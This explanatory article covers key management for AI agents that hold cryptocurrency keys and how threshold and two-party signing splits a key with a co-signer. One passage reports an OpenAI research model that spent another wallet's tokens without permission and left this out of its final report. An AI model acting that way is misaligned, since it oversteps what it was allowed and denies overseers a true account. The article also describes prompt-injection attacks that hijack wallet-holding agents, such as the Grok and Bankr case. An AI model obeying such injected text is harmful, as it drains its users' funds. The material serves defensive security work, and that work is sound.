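# Splitting an AI Agent's Private Key with Its User or a Trusted Third Party

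## Why is it dangerous for an AI agent to hold a private key?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person with little supervision. The person states a goal in ordinary language, and a large language model works out the steps and takes them, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Some agents now handle money. Marino and Juels (2025) write in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that the number of agents using cryptocurrency rose sharply within a year.

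To spend cryptocurrency, an agent needs a private key, a secret number that lets its holder sign messages or decrypt data in the owner's name. Anyone who takes over the agent may also be able to use the key. One defence is to divide the key between the agent and someone else. Knowing what a key does and how agents have lost control of theirs helps in judging this defence.

### Keys and signatures

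Every private key has a matching public key, which the owner can give to anyone. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrency networks, the private key is a whole number *d* of up to 78 digits, and the public key is *Q* = *dG*. *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, the same for every user, and *dG* means *d* copies of *G* added together using the curve's addition rule. A computer can calculate *Q* from *d* in well under a second. Nobody has published a method for calculating *d* from *Q* that existing computers could finish in a practical amount of time.

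A digital signature is a short piece of data that ties a message to a key. The Schnorr scheme, which Bitcoin supports, has the simplest algebra. To sign a message *m*, the holder of *d* picks a fresh random number *k*, computes *R* = *kG*, and feeds *R*, *Q* and *m* into a standard scrambling function (a hash) to get a number *e*. The holder then computes

*s* = *k* + *e*·*d* (mod *n*),

where *n* is the number of distinct points that multiples of *G* can reach. The signature is the pair (*R*, *s*). Anyone who knows *Q* can recompute *e* and check that

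*sG* = *R* + *eQ*,

which holds because *sG* = *kG* + *e*(*dG*). Change one letter of the message and *e* changes, so the check fails. Ethereum accounts ordinarily use another scheme, ECDSA, with messier algebra and the same effect.

The verifier learns from this only that someone who could use *d* signed *m*, not whether the owner wanted the signature or knew about it.

The most obvious use of an agent's key is payment, since a cryptocurrency transfer is a signed message that the network accepts. Marino and Juels describe toolkits that give agents wallets, and a payment standard, x402, that lets websites charge agents directly. Keys also prove identity. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, keeps a key that identifies that computer to paired devices and services. A software developer's agent might sign code so that customers' machines accept an update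 as genuine, and an office agent might sign contracts. Other keys decrypt data. Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2026), in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, describes an agent that can read his messages on Signal, an encrypted chat service, only because software on his side holds the decryption keys.

People often give software their passwords and account credentials, but a bank or website can usually cancel a stolen credential and sometimes undo what the thief did with it. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls blockchain signing power a bearer asset rather than a revocable permission, because anyone who holds the key controls the assets. The network will not reverse a finished transfer. Issuers of some tokens can freeze them, but whether they do so in time depends on luck and speed.

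### How keys come to be misused

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

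The best-documented loss happened on 4 May 2026. Bankr, a trading service that takes commands in plain language, automatically creates a wallet for any account on the social network X that interacts with it, and one of those accounts belonged to Grok, X's chatbot. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), someone posted a message in Morse code, Grok decoded it in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot, and the bot treated the reply as a command. It sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000, to the attacker, who never had access to the private key. Bankr's developer later said that 80% of the funds had been returned. An earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent such attacks, but this protection was lost in a rewrite.

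How often injection works depends heavily on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models of the time. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against each model. For newer models, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July 2026 results in which an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own August tests, Sol's average failure rate was 3.77% when the attack arrived through tools or outside content, compared with about 0.05% for one kind of attack typed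 directly into the chat.

AI agents are getting harder to hijack. Anthropic's testers failed to hijack an Opus 5 browser agent in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the documentation for two later Anthropic models, reports further improvement. But a low attack success rate is less reassuring when the agent holds a private key than in most other cases. Single attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate carried over to the open web, which nobody has established, a poisoned page read by 10,000 wallet-holding agents would cause about 20 fraudulent transfers.

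An attacker can also break into the machine instead of relying on persuasion. The security firm Hudson Rock found a real case in which an infostealer, malware that searches a computer for credentials and sends them to its operator, had copied a victim's entire OpenClaw folder, including a file that contained the agent's private key. The Hacker News (2026) reported the case in February and said the firm believed the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf product on sale since 2018. The operator doesn't seem to have been looking for agents, since the program copied files with promising names. Hudson Rock warned that a thief with the key could sign messages as the victim's device and might get into encrypted logs and linked cloud services, but it did not report that anyone had done so.

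Users sometimes give attackers access to their agents by installing malicious skills. Skills are downloadable folders of instructions and code that extend an OpenClaw agent. Strangers write most of them, and an installed skill typically runs with all of the user's privileges. Buterin's post quotes a widely repeated figure that about 15% of skills contain malicious instructions, in words that closely match a press release of 4 February 2026 from Gen (2026), the company behind Norton antivirus. Gen was launching a skill scanner and reported malicious instructions in "nearly 15% of the skills seen". It did not disclose how many skills it had seen, how it had picked them or what it counted as malicious. A day later, Gen's Corrons (2026) dropped the qualifier "seen" in *How to use OpenClaw safely* and wrote of nearly 15% of OpenClaw skills. There seems to be no published study behind the figure.

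Researchers who did publish their counts found much less. The security company Snyk, in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026), confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 2% if each was in a different skill. It also found a critical security flaw in 13.4% of the skills, which is close to Gen's number but counts careless skills as well as malicious ones. In *MalSkills* (2026), an automated scan of 150,108 skills flagged 620, and the researchers confirmed 400 of those by hand, about 0.3% of the total. The true share is higher, since the scanner will have missed some. Scanners also disagree widely. Rivera, Appel and Paz compared three of them on 67,453 skills in *ClawHub Security Signals*, and all three flagged the same skill only 0.69% of the time. The confirmed cases seem to put the share of malicious skills between 0.3% and 2%, and the 15% figure is best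 not used.

The intruder doesn't even have to be on the agent's machine. Many developers send their agents' requests to language models through third-party relays, called routers, which can alter the replies. *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* (Frances, 2026) reports that University of California researchers tested 428 routers. Nine injected malicious code into the commands that agents then executed, and one router drained ether, Ethereum's currency, from a researcher's wallet.

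An agent can also lose or misuse funds without an attacker. Marino and Juels recount how an OpenClaw agent named Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 when it meant to tip them $100. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a more deliberate case, in which an OpenAI research model spent tokens without permission on 26 June 2026. Its task was to get a trading app running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose tokens have little real value, but it had no funded wallet. When it couldn't get free test tokens, it wrote a script to check 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases (lists of words that unlock a wallet) were public, found one with a balance, and used it to pay its fees. Its logs show that it considered whether this was allowed and decided it was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless.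 It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it three months later in an audit.

OpenAI acknowledged that the model substituted its own judgment for the account holder's permission. The sum was trivial and the key wasn't the agent's own, but a model that reasons this way while holding a key to real money is a risk even without an attacker.

### Stealing a key and misusing it

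A thief who copies an agent's private key can sign with it from another country a year later, without further access to the agent or its machine. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Removing any malware used in the theft doesn't help, because the thief already has the key. The owner has to make a new key, move every asset to it, and get everyone who trusted the old public key to stop trusting it. If the stolen key decrypts data, these steps still won't protect old messages that the thief has copies of.

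An attacker misuses a key by taking control of the agent and making it sign, without ever learning the key itself. The attacker therefore depends on the agent to keep running and obeying, and the signing stops once the owner cuts the connection. Even so, one signature can empty a wallet, and before the connection is cut the attacker may obtain a standing permission, a signed authorisation that lets someone act later without a further signature. Each signing request has to go through the agent, and another party could in principle inspect it.

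The Grok transfer was misuse. Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account, and the wallet's key was still safe to use. The OpenClaw infection was theft, and wiping the computer within the hour would not have undone it. Lobstar Wilde's tip was also misuse, but the agent did it on its own.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a key was stolen or misused. On 19 May 2026 Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) gives two incompatible explanations. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the link between Grok and Bankr's bot to make unauthorised transactions, which would be misuse. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account, which suggested that the attacker had the keys. Bankr told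 affected users to abandon their wallets and create new ones on a clean device, which is the remedy for theft and also sensible when the cause is uncertain.

### The problem as Ethereum researchers pose it

*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on the Ethereum Research forum, considers a user who gives an agent a private key to valuable assets and wants it to act without supervision. Running a large model takes more computing power than a phone or laptop has, so the agent may have to run on a remote server that the user has no strong reason to trust. The agent must be able to sign with the key there, but the assets must stay safe even if an attacker takes over the server.

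The post treats an agent on the user's own device as the easy case, but this understates the risk, since the stolen key that Hudson Rock found was on a personal computer. More importantly, the goal is to protect the assets, and keeping the key secret is only part of that. An attacker who controls the server can request signatures exactly as the agent would, so a design that only prevents key theft still leaves the assets at risk.

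The post proposes splitting the key, in addition to protected hardware, obfuscated code and proofs of correct computation. The user runs several copies of the agent on different machines and gives each a key share, a part of the key that can't be used to sign without enough of the others. The copies agree on a transaction and sign it jointly without ever putting the whole key together, and the key stays safe as long as most of the machines do. This protects well against a break-in at one server but less well against prompt injection, because copies of one agent that read the same poisoned page may all be fooled by it. That is a reason to give a share to someone who isn't a copy of the agent.

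The basic proposal is to split the private key between the agent and a co-signer, which can be the user, a separate device or an outside service. Both must take part to produce a signature. An intruder who copies everything on the agent's server gets only one share, which can't sign anything alone, and an attacker who controls the agent still needs the co-signer to approve each request.

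## How can two parties use one key that neither of them holds?

The agent holds one key share and the co-signer holds the other. The simplest way for them to sign a payment is reassembly, in which the agent asks for the co-signer's share, rebuilds the private key, signs, and deletes the key. Reassembly protects a key that sits unused on a disk, but it does little against an attacker who is already on the agent's machine.

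### Reassembly and joint signing

Suppose such an attacker waits until the user approves one $20 payment. The co-signer sends its share, and for a fraction of a second the whole key is in memory that the attacker can read. If the attacker copies the key, they can sign anything from then on without the co-signer knowing.

Lindell's *Fast Secure Two-Party ECDSA Signing* (2017) rejects reassembling the key because whoever rebuilds it can sign alone after the first use. Mooney's *An Exploration of 2P-ECDSA* (2020) adds that everyone else then has to trust that party to delete the key. On a compromised machine, the attacker's software would control the deletion. If the co-signer rebuilds the key instead, the co-signer can keep it. Xu and Sandhu's *A Scalable and Secure Cryptographic Service* objects similarly to an older arrangement, in which a server stores the whole key and the user downloads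 it with a password. Anyone who has broken into the user's computer still gets the key, and the user has to trust the server too.

In joint signing, which the industry often calls MPC (multi-party computation), each party keeps its own share. The co-signer uses its share to compute a partial signature for one message and sends only that partial signature to the agent. The agent computes its own partial signature and combines the two into an ordinary signature. An attacker who controls the agent can get that signature but must ask the co-signer again for each new one.

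### A worked example with RSA

RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s, is the simplest example of how two parties can use a key without assembling it. The public key is two numbers, *n* and *e*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. The private key is a third number, *d*. To sign a message, the owner raises its hash to the power *d* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*. To verify the signature, anyone can raise it to the power *e*, take the remainder again, and check that the result is the hash.

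Suppose the primes are 61 and 53, so that *n* = 3233, with *e* = 17 and *d* = 2753. The agent gets the share 1000 and the co-signer gets 1753, which add up to *d*. They want to sign a message whose hash is 2790.

1. The agent computes 2790^1000 mod 3233 = 1904.
2. The co-signer decides whether to approve the message. If it does, it computes 2790^1753 mod 3233 = 3177 and sends the result to the agent.
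3. The agent multiplies the two partial signatures. 1904 × 3177 = 6,049,008, which leaves a remainder of 65 when divided by 3233. The signature is 65.
4. Anyone can check that 65^17 mod 3233 = 2790.

This works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the product is 2790^2753, even though no machine added 1000 and 1753. The whole key would also have produced 65, so the verifier needs no new software and can't tell that two parties were involved.

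The attacker on the agent's machine has seen 3177, which helps only with the hash 2790. To work out the co-signer's share from 3177, the attacker must find which power of 2790 leaves that remainder when divided by *n*. A computer can do this by trial when *n* is 3233, but not when *n* has hundreds of digits. The bare arithmetic has one loophole, since multiplying the partial signatures for two hashes gives a partial signature for their product. Real systems close it by padding each hash into a long, fixed format that such a product almost never fits.

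Real keys have to be far larger because anyone can find the factors of 3233 with a pocket calculator, and whoever knows the primes can compute *d* from *e*. Regenscheid (2026) lists a current RSA key size of 384 bytes, enough for a number of about 925 digits. Nobody has published a way to factor a number like that on existing computers.

Real shares also have to be random. The round number 1000 is a bad choice because a thief who stole the co-signer's 1753 and suspected that the other share was round would need only a few guesses. In *A Method for Fast Revocation of Public Key Certificates and Security Capabilities*, Boneh, Ding and colleagues (2001) draw the co-signer's share at random from the whole range between 1 and *n*, and the user gets what is left. They argue that the co-signer's replies then give an attacker no new way to break the key, since the attacker could have simulated the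 co-signer using a random number.

### Schnorr signatures

Cryptocurrency keys use elliptic curves instead of RSA. In a Schnorr signature the private key only gets multiplied by a public number and added to a random one, which makes it easy to divide. Call the private key *x* this time, with the agent holding *x*₁ and the co-signer *x*₂, so that *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. The public key is *Q* = *x*₁*G* + *x*₂*G*. The letter *e* now stands for the hash in the Schnorr formula and has nothing to do with RSA's 17. All sums wrap around as in ordinary Schnorr signing. To sign a message *m*:

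1. Each party picks a fresh random number *k*ᵢ, its nonce, and computes the point *R*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ*G*.
2. Each sends the other a hash of its point. The hash commits the sender to the point without revealing it.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, the parties reveal *R*₁ and *R*₂, and each checks the other's point against the hash.
4. Both compute *R* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ and then *e*, the hash of *R*, *Q* and *m*.
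5. Each computes its partial signature *s*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ + *e*·*x*ᵢ, and the co-signer sends its own to the agent.
6. The agent adds them up: *s* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ = (*k*₁ + *k*₂) + *e*·(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

The pair (*R*, *s*) is an ordinary Schnorr signature. If it fails verification, the agent can tell whether the co-signer is at fault by checking whether *s*₂*G* = *R*₂ + *e*·*x*₂*G*.

Without the hashes in step 2, a compromised agent could forge signatures. If the co-signer revealed *R*₂ first, the attacker could open a few hundred signing sessions at once, each for a harmless payment, and collect the co-signer's *R*₂ from every session before replying. Since *e* depends on *R*, and *R* includes the agent's *R*₁, the attacker could search for values of *R*₁ that make the *e* values of the harmless sessions add up to the *e* of a different message, such as a transfer of everything in the wallet. Once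 the co-signer completed the harmless sessions, the sum of its replies would be a valid partial signature for the transfer, which it never saw. The hashes prevent this by making the agent commit to *R*₁ before it learns *R*₂.

Nonces cause another problem. A repeated or guessable nonce gives away the private key, and *Improving security for users of decentralized exchanges through multiparty computation*, a 2021 paper, notes that most ECDSA software therefore computes it from a fixed recipe instead of trusting a random number generator. That is sensible for one signer and dangerous for two. If the co-signer's *k*₂ depended only on its share and the message, a compromised agent could request the same payment twice with a different *R*₁ each time. It would get back

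*s*₂ = *k*₂ + *e*·*x*₂ and *s*₂′ = *k*₂ + *e*′·*x*₂.

Subtracting one response from the other removes *k*₂ and gives the attacker the co-signer's share, *x*₂ = (*s*₂ − *s*₂′)/(*e* − *e*′). *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (Goldberg and Wood, 2022) therefore describes a signing procedure that is deliberately not deterministic, and warns that a single malicious signer could otherwise recover the key.

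FROST lets two or more signers produce a Schnorr signature together in two rounds of messages, instead of the three needed by the procedure above. Each signer publishes two nonce points and scales the second by a hash of the message and everyone's points. If an attacker changes its own points, the other signers' contributions also change, which prevents the attack that uses many sessions.

### Why ECDSA is harder

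The formula for ECDSA, which Ethereum accounts and many Bitcoin ones use, is

*s* = *k*⁻¹·(*z* + *r*·*x*),

where *z* is the message's hash, *r* is a number that anyone can read off the point *R* = *kG*, and *k*⁻¹ is the inverse of the nonce, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k*.

The nonce's inverse is hard to compute when the parties' numbers add up to the nonce, because the inverse of a sum is generally not the sum of the inverses. Working modulo 11, for example, the inverse of 2 is 6 (since 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1) and the inverse of 3 is 4. If the nonce is the sum 2 + 3 = 5, its inverse is 9, but adding the parties' inverses gives 10. Two parties who hold 2 and 3 can't get 9 by each working on its own number. If the nonce is instead the product 2 × 3 = 6, its inverse is 2, and the parties can get this by multiplying their inverses, since 6 × 4 = 24, which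 leaves a remainder of 2.

MacKenzie and Reiter (2001), in *Two-Party Generation of DSA Signatures*, built on this for DSA, the older scheme from which ECDSA derives. They divided both the key and the nonce into factors, *x* = *x*₁·*x*₂ and *k* = *k*₁·*k*₂. This makes the inverse easy to compute, but it makes the addition inside the brackets hard because neither party knows *x*. They handled the addition with encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Each party also had to prove that it had encrypted the right numbers without revealing them, and those proofs made the protocol slow.

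Lindell found a way to drop most of the proofs. His protocol uses Paillier encryption, in which anyone who has the encryptions of two numbers can produce the encryption of their sum, or multiply an encrypted number by a known one, without learning what is inside. When the parties create the key, one of them, say the agent, encrypts *x*₁ so that only it can decrypt the result. It gives this ciphertext to the co-signer with a proof that the content is correct. Signing then goes as follows:

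1. The agent picks *k*₁ and the co-signer picks *k*₂. They exchange *k*₁*G* and *k*₂*G*, and each multiplies the other's point by its own number to get *R* = *k*₁*k*₂*G*, which gives them *r*.
2. The co-signer works on the ciphertext of *x*₁ until it has an encryption of *k*₂⁻¹·(*z* + *r*·*x*₁·*x*₂). It adds some random noise that will later cancel out and sends the result to the agent.
3. The agent decrypts it and multiplies by *k*₁⁻¹. The result is *s*.
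4. The agent checks the signature against the public key.

Step 4 replaces the computationally intensive proofs, because if the co-signer cheats in step 2, the signature is invalid and the agent notices. Lindell measured about 37 milliseconds per signature, roughly a hundred times faster than the best earlier protocol. Lindell's later version adds that the parties can safely run several signings at once only if a failure in one stops them all. Software that continues after a failure can leak the agent's share bit by bit.

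*Secure Two-party Threshold ECDSA from ECDSA Assumptions* (Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, 2018) uses oblivious transfer instead of Paillier. In oblivious transfer, one party offers two numbers and the other takes one of them. The first party doesn't learn which number was taken, and the second doesn't learn the other number. Two parties can use this to turn a product of their secrets into a sum.

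Suppose the agent's secret is 7 and the co-signer's is 5, which is 101 in binary, or 4 + 1. The agent picks three random numbers, 4, 9 and 2, and offers the co-signer three choices: 4 or 4 + 7, 9 or 9 + 14, and 2 or 2 + 28. The co-signer reads its binary digits from right to left, taking the second number for each 1 and the first for each 0, and gets 11 + 9 + 30 = 50. The agent keeps −(4 + 9 + 2) = −15. The two results add up to 35, which is 7 × 5, and neither party has learned the other's secret. With a few such multiplications, the parties can compute an ECDSA signature as a sum of two parts.

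A cheating agent could learn a bit of the co-signer's secret by corrupting one of the numbers it offers and seeing whether the signing fails. HashCloak's *(2, n) case from Doerner et al. (2018)* explains that the protocol encodes the secret with redundancy so that a few leaked bits reveal nothing useful. Doerner and colleagues now recommend their three-round protocol from 2023 instead.

### Two shares out of three

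All of these constructions are 2-of-2, so losing either share means losing the key. A 2-of-3 arrangement adds a spare share, which the user might keep in a drawer. The usual method for making the shares comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir. In the 2-of-3 case, each share is a point on a straight line, and any two points are enough to recover the line and, from it, the key.

Let the secret be 42 and do all arithmetic modulo the prime 101. Pick a random slope, say 70, and take the line *f*(*t*) = 42 + 70*t*. The shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

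| Holder | Point | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | *t* = 1 | 112 mod 101 = 11 |
| Co-signer | *t* = 2 | 182 mod 101 = 81 |
| Spare | *t* = 3 | 252 mod 101 = 50 |

Two points determine a line, and the secret is the line's value at 0. The agent's and co-signer's shares give 2 × 11 − 81 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101. The co-signer's share and the spare give 3 × 81 − 2 × 50 = 143, which is also 42 modulo 101. Someone who has only the agent's share, 11, learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 101 possible secrets has exactly one line through that point. For a threshold of three, the same method uses a parabola.

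Mooney warns that recovering the secret this way also reassembles the key and leaves one participant holding all of it. But the parties can sign without recovering it. The agent multiplies its share by 2 on its own machine and gets 22, and the co-signer multiplies its share by −1 and gets −81, which is 20 modulo 101. Since 22 + 20 = 42, each party now holds one of two numbers that add up to the key, as two-party Schnorr signing requires. The multipliers depend only on which two parties are signing, so they needn't be secret. The phrase "we use Shamir's secret sharing" therefore doesn't show whether a product ever puts the key together.

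### Where the shares come from

The easy way to produce the shares is to use a dealer, who makes an ordinary key, splits it, hands out the shares and deletes the original. As long as the dealer has the original, the key's security depends entirely on the dealer.

In *Server-Supported RSA Signatures for Mobile Devices*, Buldas, Kalu and colleagues consider having either the user's phone or the server deal the key shares. If the phone deals them, malware on the phone at that moment can take the whole key and forge signatures forever without contacting the server. If the server deals them, dishonest staff can do the same. Either way, joint signing will later seem to work normally, so it won't reveal that somebody has a full copy of the key.

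With elliptic curves, the parties can create the key without a dealer. The agent picks *x*₁, the co-signer picks *x*₂, they exchange the points *x*₁*G* and *x*₂*G*, and the sum of the points is the public key. The private key is *x*₁ + *x*₂, but it is never assembled anywhere. As with nonces, the party that sends its point last must not be able to choose it based on the other's. If the agent saw *x*₂*G* first, an attacker controlling the agent could make an ordinary key pair, subtract *x*₂*G* from its public key and send the difference as the agent's point. The joint public key would then be the attacker's own public key. In Lindell's protocol, where the shares are multiplied instead of added, the first party therefore commits to its point before it sees the other's, and both parties prove that they know the secret number behind their point.

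For 2-of-3, each of the three parties picks a random line and sends the others their points on it. Each party adds up the points it has received, and the sums lie on a line that nobody has seen. This normally needs all three parties online, which is inconvenient if one share is meant to be stored offline. *Threshold ECDSA with an Offline Recovery Party* (Battagliola, Longo et al., 2020) describes a protocol in which the third party can be offline while the other two create the key, again without a dealer.

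RSA is harder, because the parties need a product of two primes that neither of them knows. In known methods, the parties jointly generate candidates and test them, and most candidates fail. Buldas and colleagues estimate that this takes hundreds of times as much work as making an ordinary RSA key. Their system, Smart-ID, avoids this by having the phone and the server each make a complete RSA key. The public key is the product of the two. The phone then splits its own private key with the server, so that someone who copies the phone's data can't test password guesses with that alone. More than 200,000 people were using Smart-ID when Buldas and colleagues described it.

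Many users who want to protect an agent already have a wallet with money in it. They can split the existing key, but then they are the dealer, and every old copy of the key still works, including the recovery phrase on paper, the backup of a previous phone and any copy stolen by an infostealer. It is usually better to create a new key jointly and move the assets to it. Splitting the old key makes more sense only when the public key would be very hard to replace, for example because thousands of customers' machines already trust it, and the owner is confident that there are no stray copies.

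### Two designs from 2001

Cryptographers had worked on dividing keys since the late 1980s, and in 2001 two groups published designs that look much like the one now proposed for AI agents.

*Networked cryptographic devices resilient to capture* (MacKenzie and Reiter, 2001) addresses the theft of devices such as laptops. A laptop would typically store its private key encrypted with a password, and a thief could copy the file and try millions of passwords. In the paper's design, the device needs a remote server each time it uses the key, so the server can count the thief's guesses. The server doesn't need to be trustworthy, because an attacker who breaks into it can't use the key without also capturing the device. The owner of a stolen device can have the key disabled, even if the thief already knows the password.

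Xu and Sandhu describe an extended version of this for RSA. The device computes its share from the password and a stored random number. It subtracts that share from *d* to get the server's share, encrypts the server's share so that only the server can read it, and keeps the ciphertext as a ticket. Then it erases *d* and both shares. To sign, the device sends the server the ticket, the message and proof that the user has entered the right password. The server decrypts the ticket, checks the proof, and returns a partial signature that the device completes. The device makes the ticket by itself, so the server needs no prior record of the user.

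This design relies on a person typing the password. An agent that works unsupervised would have to store the password next to the ticket, and a thief who copied both could get signatures from the server until somebody disabled the key. The server's ability to count and refuse requests is still useful for agents.

Boneh and colleagues wanted a quick way to revoke a person's ability to sign. In their example, an organisation has just fired an employee, Alice. The usual remedy was to publish a notice that her key was no longer valid and hope that everyone who received her signatures would check it. In their scheme, mediated RSA, Alice holds one share of the key and an online server, the mediator, holds the other. To sign a message, she sends the mediator its hash. The mediator checks a list of revoked users and, if she isn't on it, replies with a partial signature, as in the example with 3233.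 Once an administrator adds her to the list, she can't sign anything more.

Anyone who verifies one of Alice's signatures knows that she was in good standing when she made it, because she couldn't have made it otherwise. An intruder who steals the mediator's shares can undo revocations but can't sign for anyone. The weakness is that the organisation's certificate authority acts as the dealer during setup and sees every private key. Boneh and colleagues call this undesirable on the open internet but useful inside a company, which may need to read a former employee's work files. They note that joint key generation could replace the dealer.

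A compromised agent is in much the same position as Alice. The user can't be sure of getting the key share back from it, but can tell the co-signer to stop answering. But the mediator checked only whether the signer was still allowed to sign, and it couldn't have judged the message from a hash. Someone guarding an agent that reads untrusted web pages will want the co-signer to check the message's content too.

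### Decrypting with a divided key

In RSA, decryption is the same calculation as signing. If 2790 is a ciphertext instead of a hash, the agent and the co-signer compute the same 1904 and 3177, and the product, 65, is the decrypted message. With elliptic curves, decryption is simpler than signing. Each party multiplies a point from the ciphertext by its share, and the agent adds the results. The parties need no nonces, so neither has to commit to anything first.

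But the co-signer has less to go on when the key decrypts messages than when it signs payments. A payment request shows who gets how much, while a ciphertext looks like random data, so the co-signer can count requests or check which file they belong to but can't judge the content. Refusing later also achieves less, because anyone who copied a decrypted message can still read it, whereas a payment key is safe again once the co-signer stops signing. In mediated RSA, the mediator handles only a short header, which contains a key for that email alone. A compromised agent that has opened the header can keep the key and reread the email at any time.

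Splitting a key protects better against outright theft when the key is used for decryption than when it is used for signing, because replacing a stolen key can't protect old messages. A thief who steals only the agent's share can't read those messages without the co-signer, so a user who notices the theft in time can still protect any that nobody has opened.

### Standards and quantum computers

Developers can build FROST, a joint signing scheme, from its specification, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024). The specification is an informational document of the Internet Research Task Force, which means it describes the protocol without making it an internet standard.

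In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit schemes for signing, decrypting and generating keys jointly (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). If a scheme divides one of NIST's own signature algorithms, ordinary software must be able to verify the resulting signatures. NIST aims to build a public collection of reference material, which may later lead to recommendations, so a finished standard is unlikely soon. The process is also behind schedule. *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandao, 2026) announced that teams would submit full packages in October, but the last preliminary talks took place in the middle of that month, and in November NIST (2026) had still not set a deadline. It had received 60 previews, which are short descriptions of planned submissions. They include FROST,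 several two-party ECDSA schemes and a descendant of the protocol by Doerner and colleagues. The teams behind 13 of the previews reported patents or patent applications that might apply.

A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key in RSA, Schnorr and ECDSA. Splitting the key doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs only the public key. NIST's main replacement for signatures is ML-DSA, published as the standard FIPS 204. Its signatures are at least 2,420 bytes long, according to Regenscheid, compared with 64 for a typical ECDSA signature.

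ML-DSA is hard to divide, even though its central formula, *z* = *y* + *c*·*s*₁, is a random value plus a hash times a secret, just as in Schnorr. The numbers in an ML-DSA signature have to be small. Numbers that are too large could reveal something about the secret, so the signer discards them and starts again. *TALUS* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle, because one of the checks involves a second secret, and parties who each hold only a share of it need several rounds of messages to carry out the check. Shamir's method adds to the difficulty because its multipliers can be very large. One older approach hides them with a large amount of random noise, but *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) puts the resulting signatures at about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, and ordinary ML-DSA software rejects them.

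In *TALUS*, the parties do the difficult check before the message arrives. At the middle security level, about 31.7% of random values pass, so the parties try about three on average to find one that passes, and they store the good ones for later. Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues (2026) write in *LaTSEC* that other schemes compatible with ML-DSA either need more rounds of messages or work only for small groups. The limit on group size hardly matters here, since an agent and a co-signer are only two parties. Their own scheme is designed for large groups, and in their main example at least 46 of 60 parties must take part to sign.

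NIST's list contains three proposals for splitting ML-DSA keys, called Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. The Mithril and TALUS teams reported possible patent claims. An agent that signs contracts or software updates could use one of these schemes once its customers' software accepts ML-DSA signatures. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet has to wait until its network accepts them, and its user must choose a Schnorr or ECDSA protocol in the meantime.

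## What can an attacker who controls the agent still do?

An attacker who takes over the agent gets its share of the key and can ask the co-signer to sign messages for as long as the break-in lasts. Joint signing limits what the attacker gains, and cryptographers define that limit with a game.

### The guarantee

The attacker starts the game with the agent's share. They can ask the co-signer to sign as many messages as they like, choose each one after seeing the earlier replies, and send badly formed data instead of following the protocol. To win, they must produce a valid signature on a message the co-signer never agreed to sign. A joint signing scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

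This test is demanding because the attacker chooses the messages. RSA without padding fails it because an attacker can multiply the partial signatures for harmless hashes to get one for another hash.

In *Fast Multiparty Threshold ECDSA with Fast Trustless Setup*, Gennaro and Goldfeder define a threshold *t* such that any *t* + 1 participants can sign but no smaller group can. For an agent and a co-signer, *t* is 1. Gennaro and Goldfeder proved their scheme secure even if most participants are dishonest. *DAO to (Anonymous) DAO Transactions* (2026) defines a forgery as a signature on a message that no large enough group authorised, and requires protection against forgery to last through many signing sessions.

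The guarantee covers what the co-signer agreed to, which may not be what the user wanted. If the co-signer approves a payment to a thief because the request looked like an ordinary invoice, the signature isn't a forgery. A second signature on a message the co-signer has already approved isn't a forgery either, so a message needs a serial number or a date if acting on it twice would do harm. The attacker can also make signing fail at any time by withholding the agent's part.

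### What the guarantee assumes

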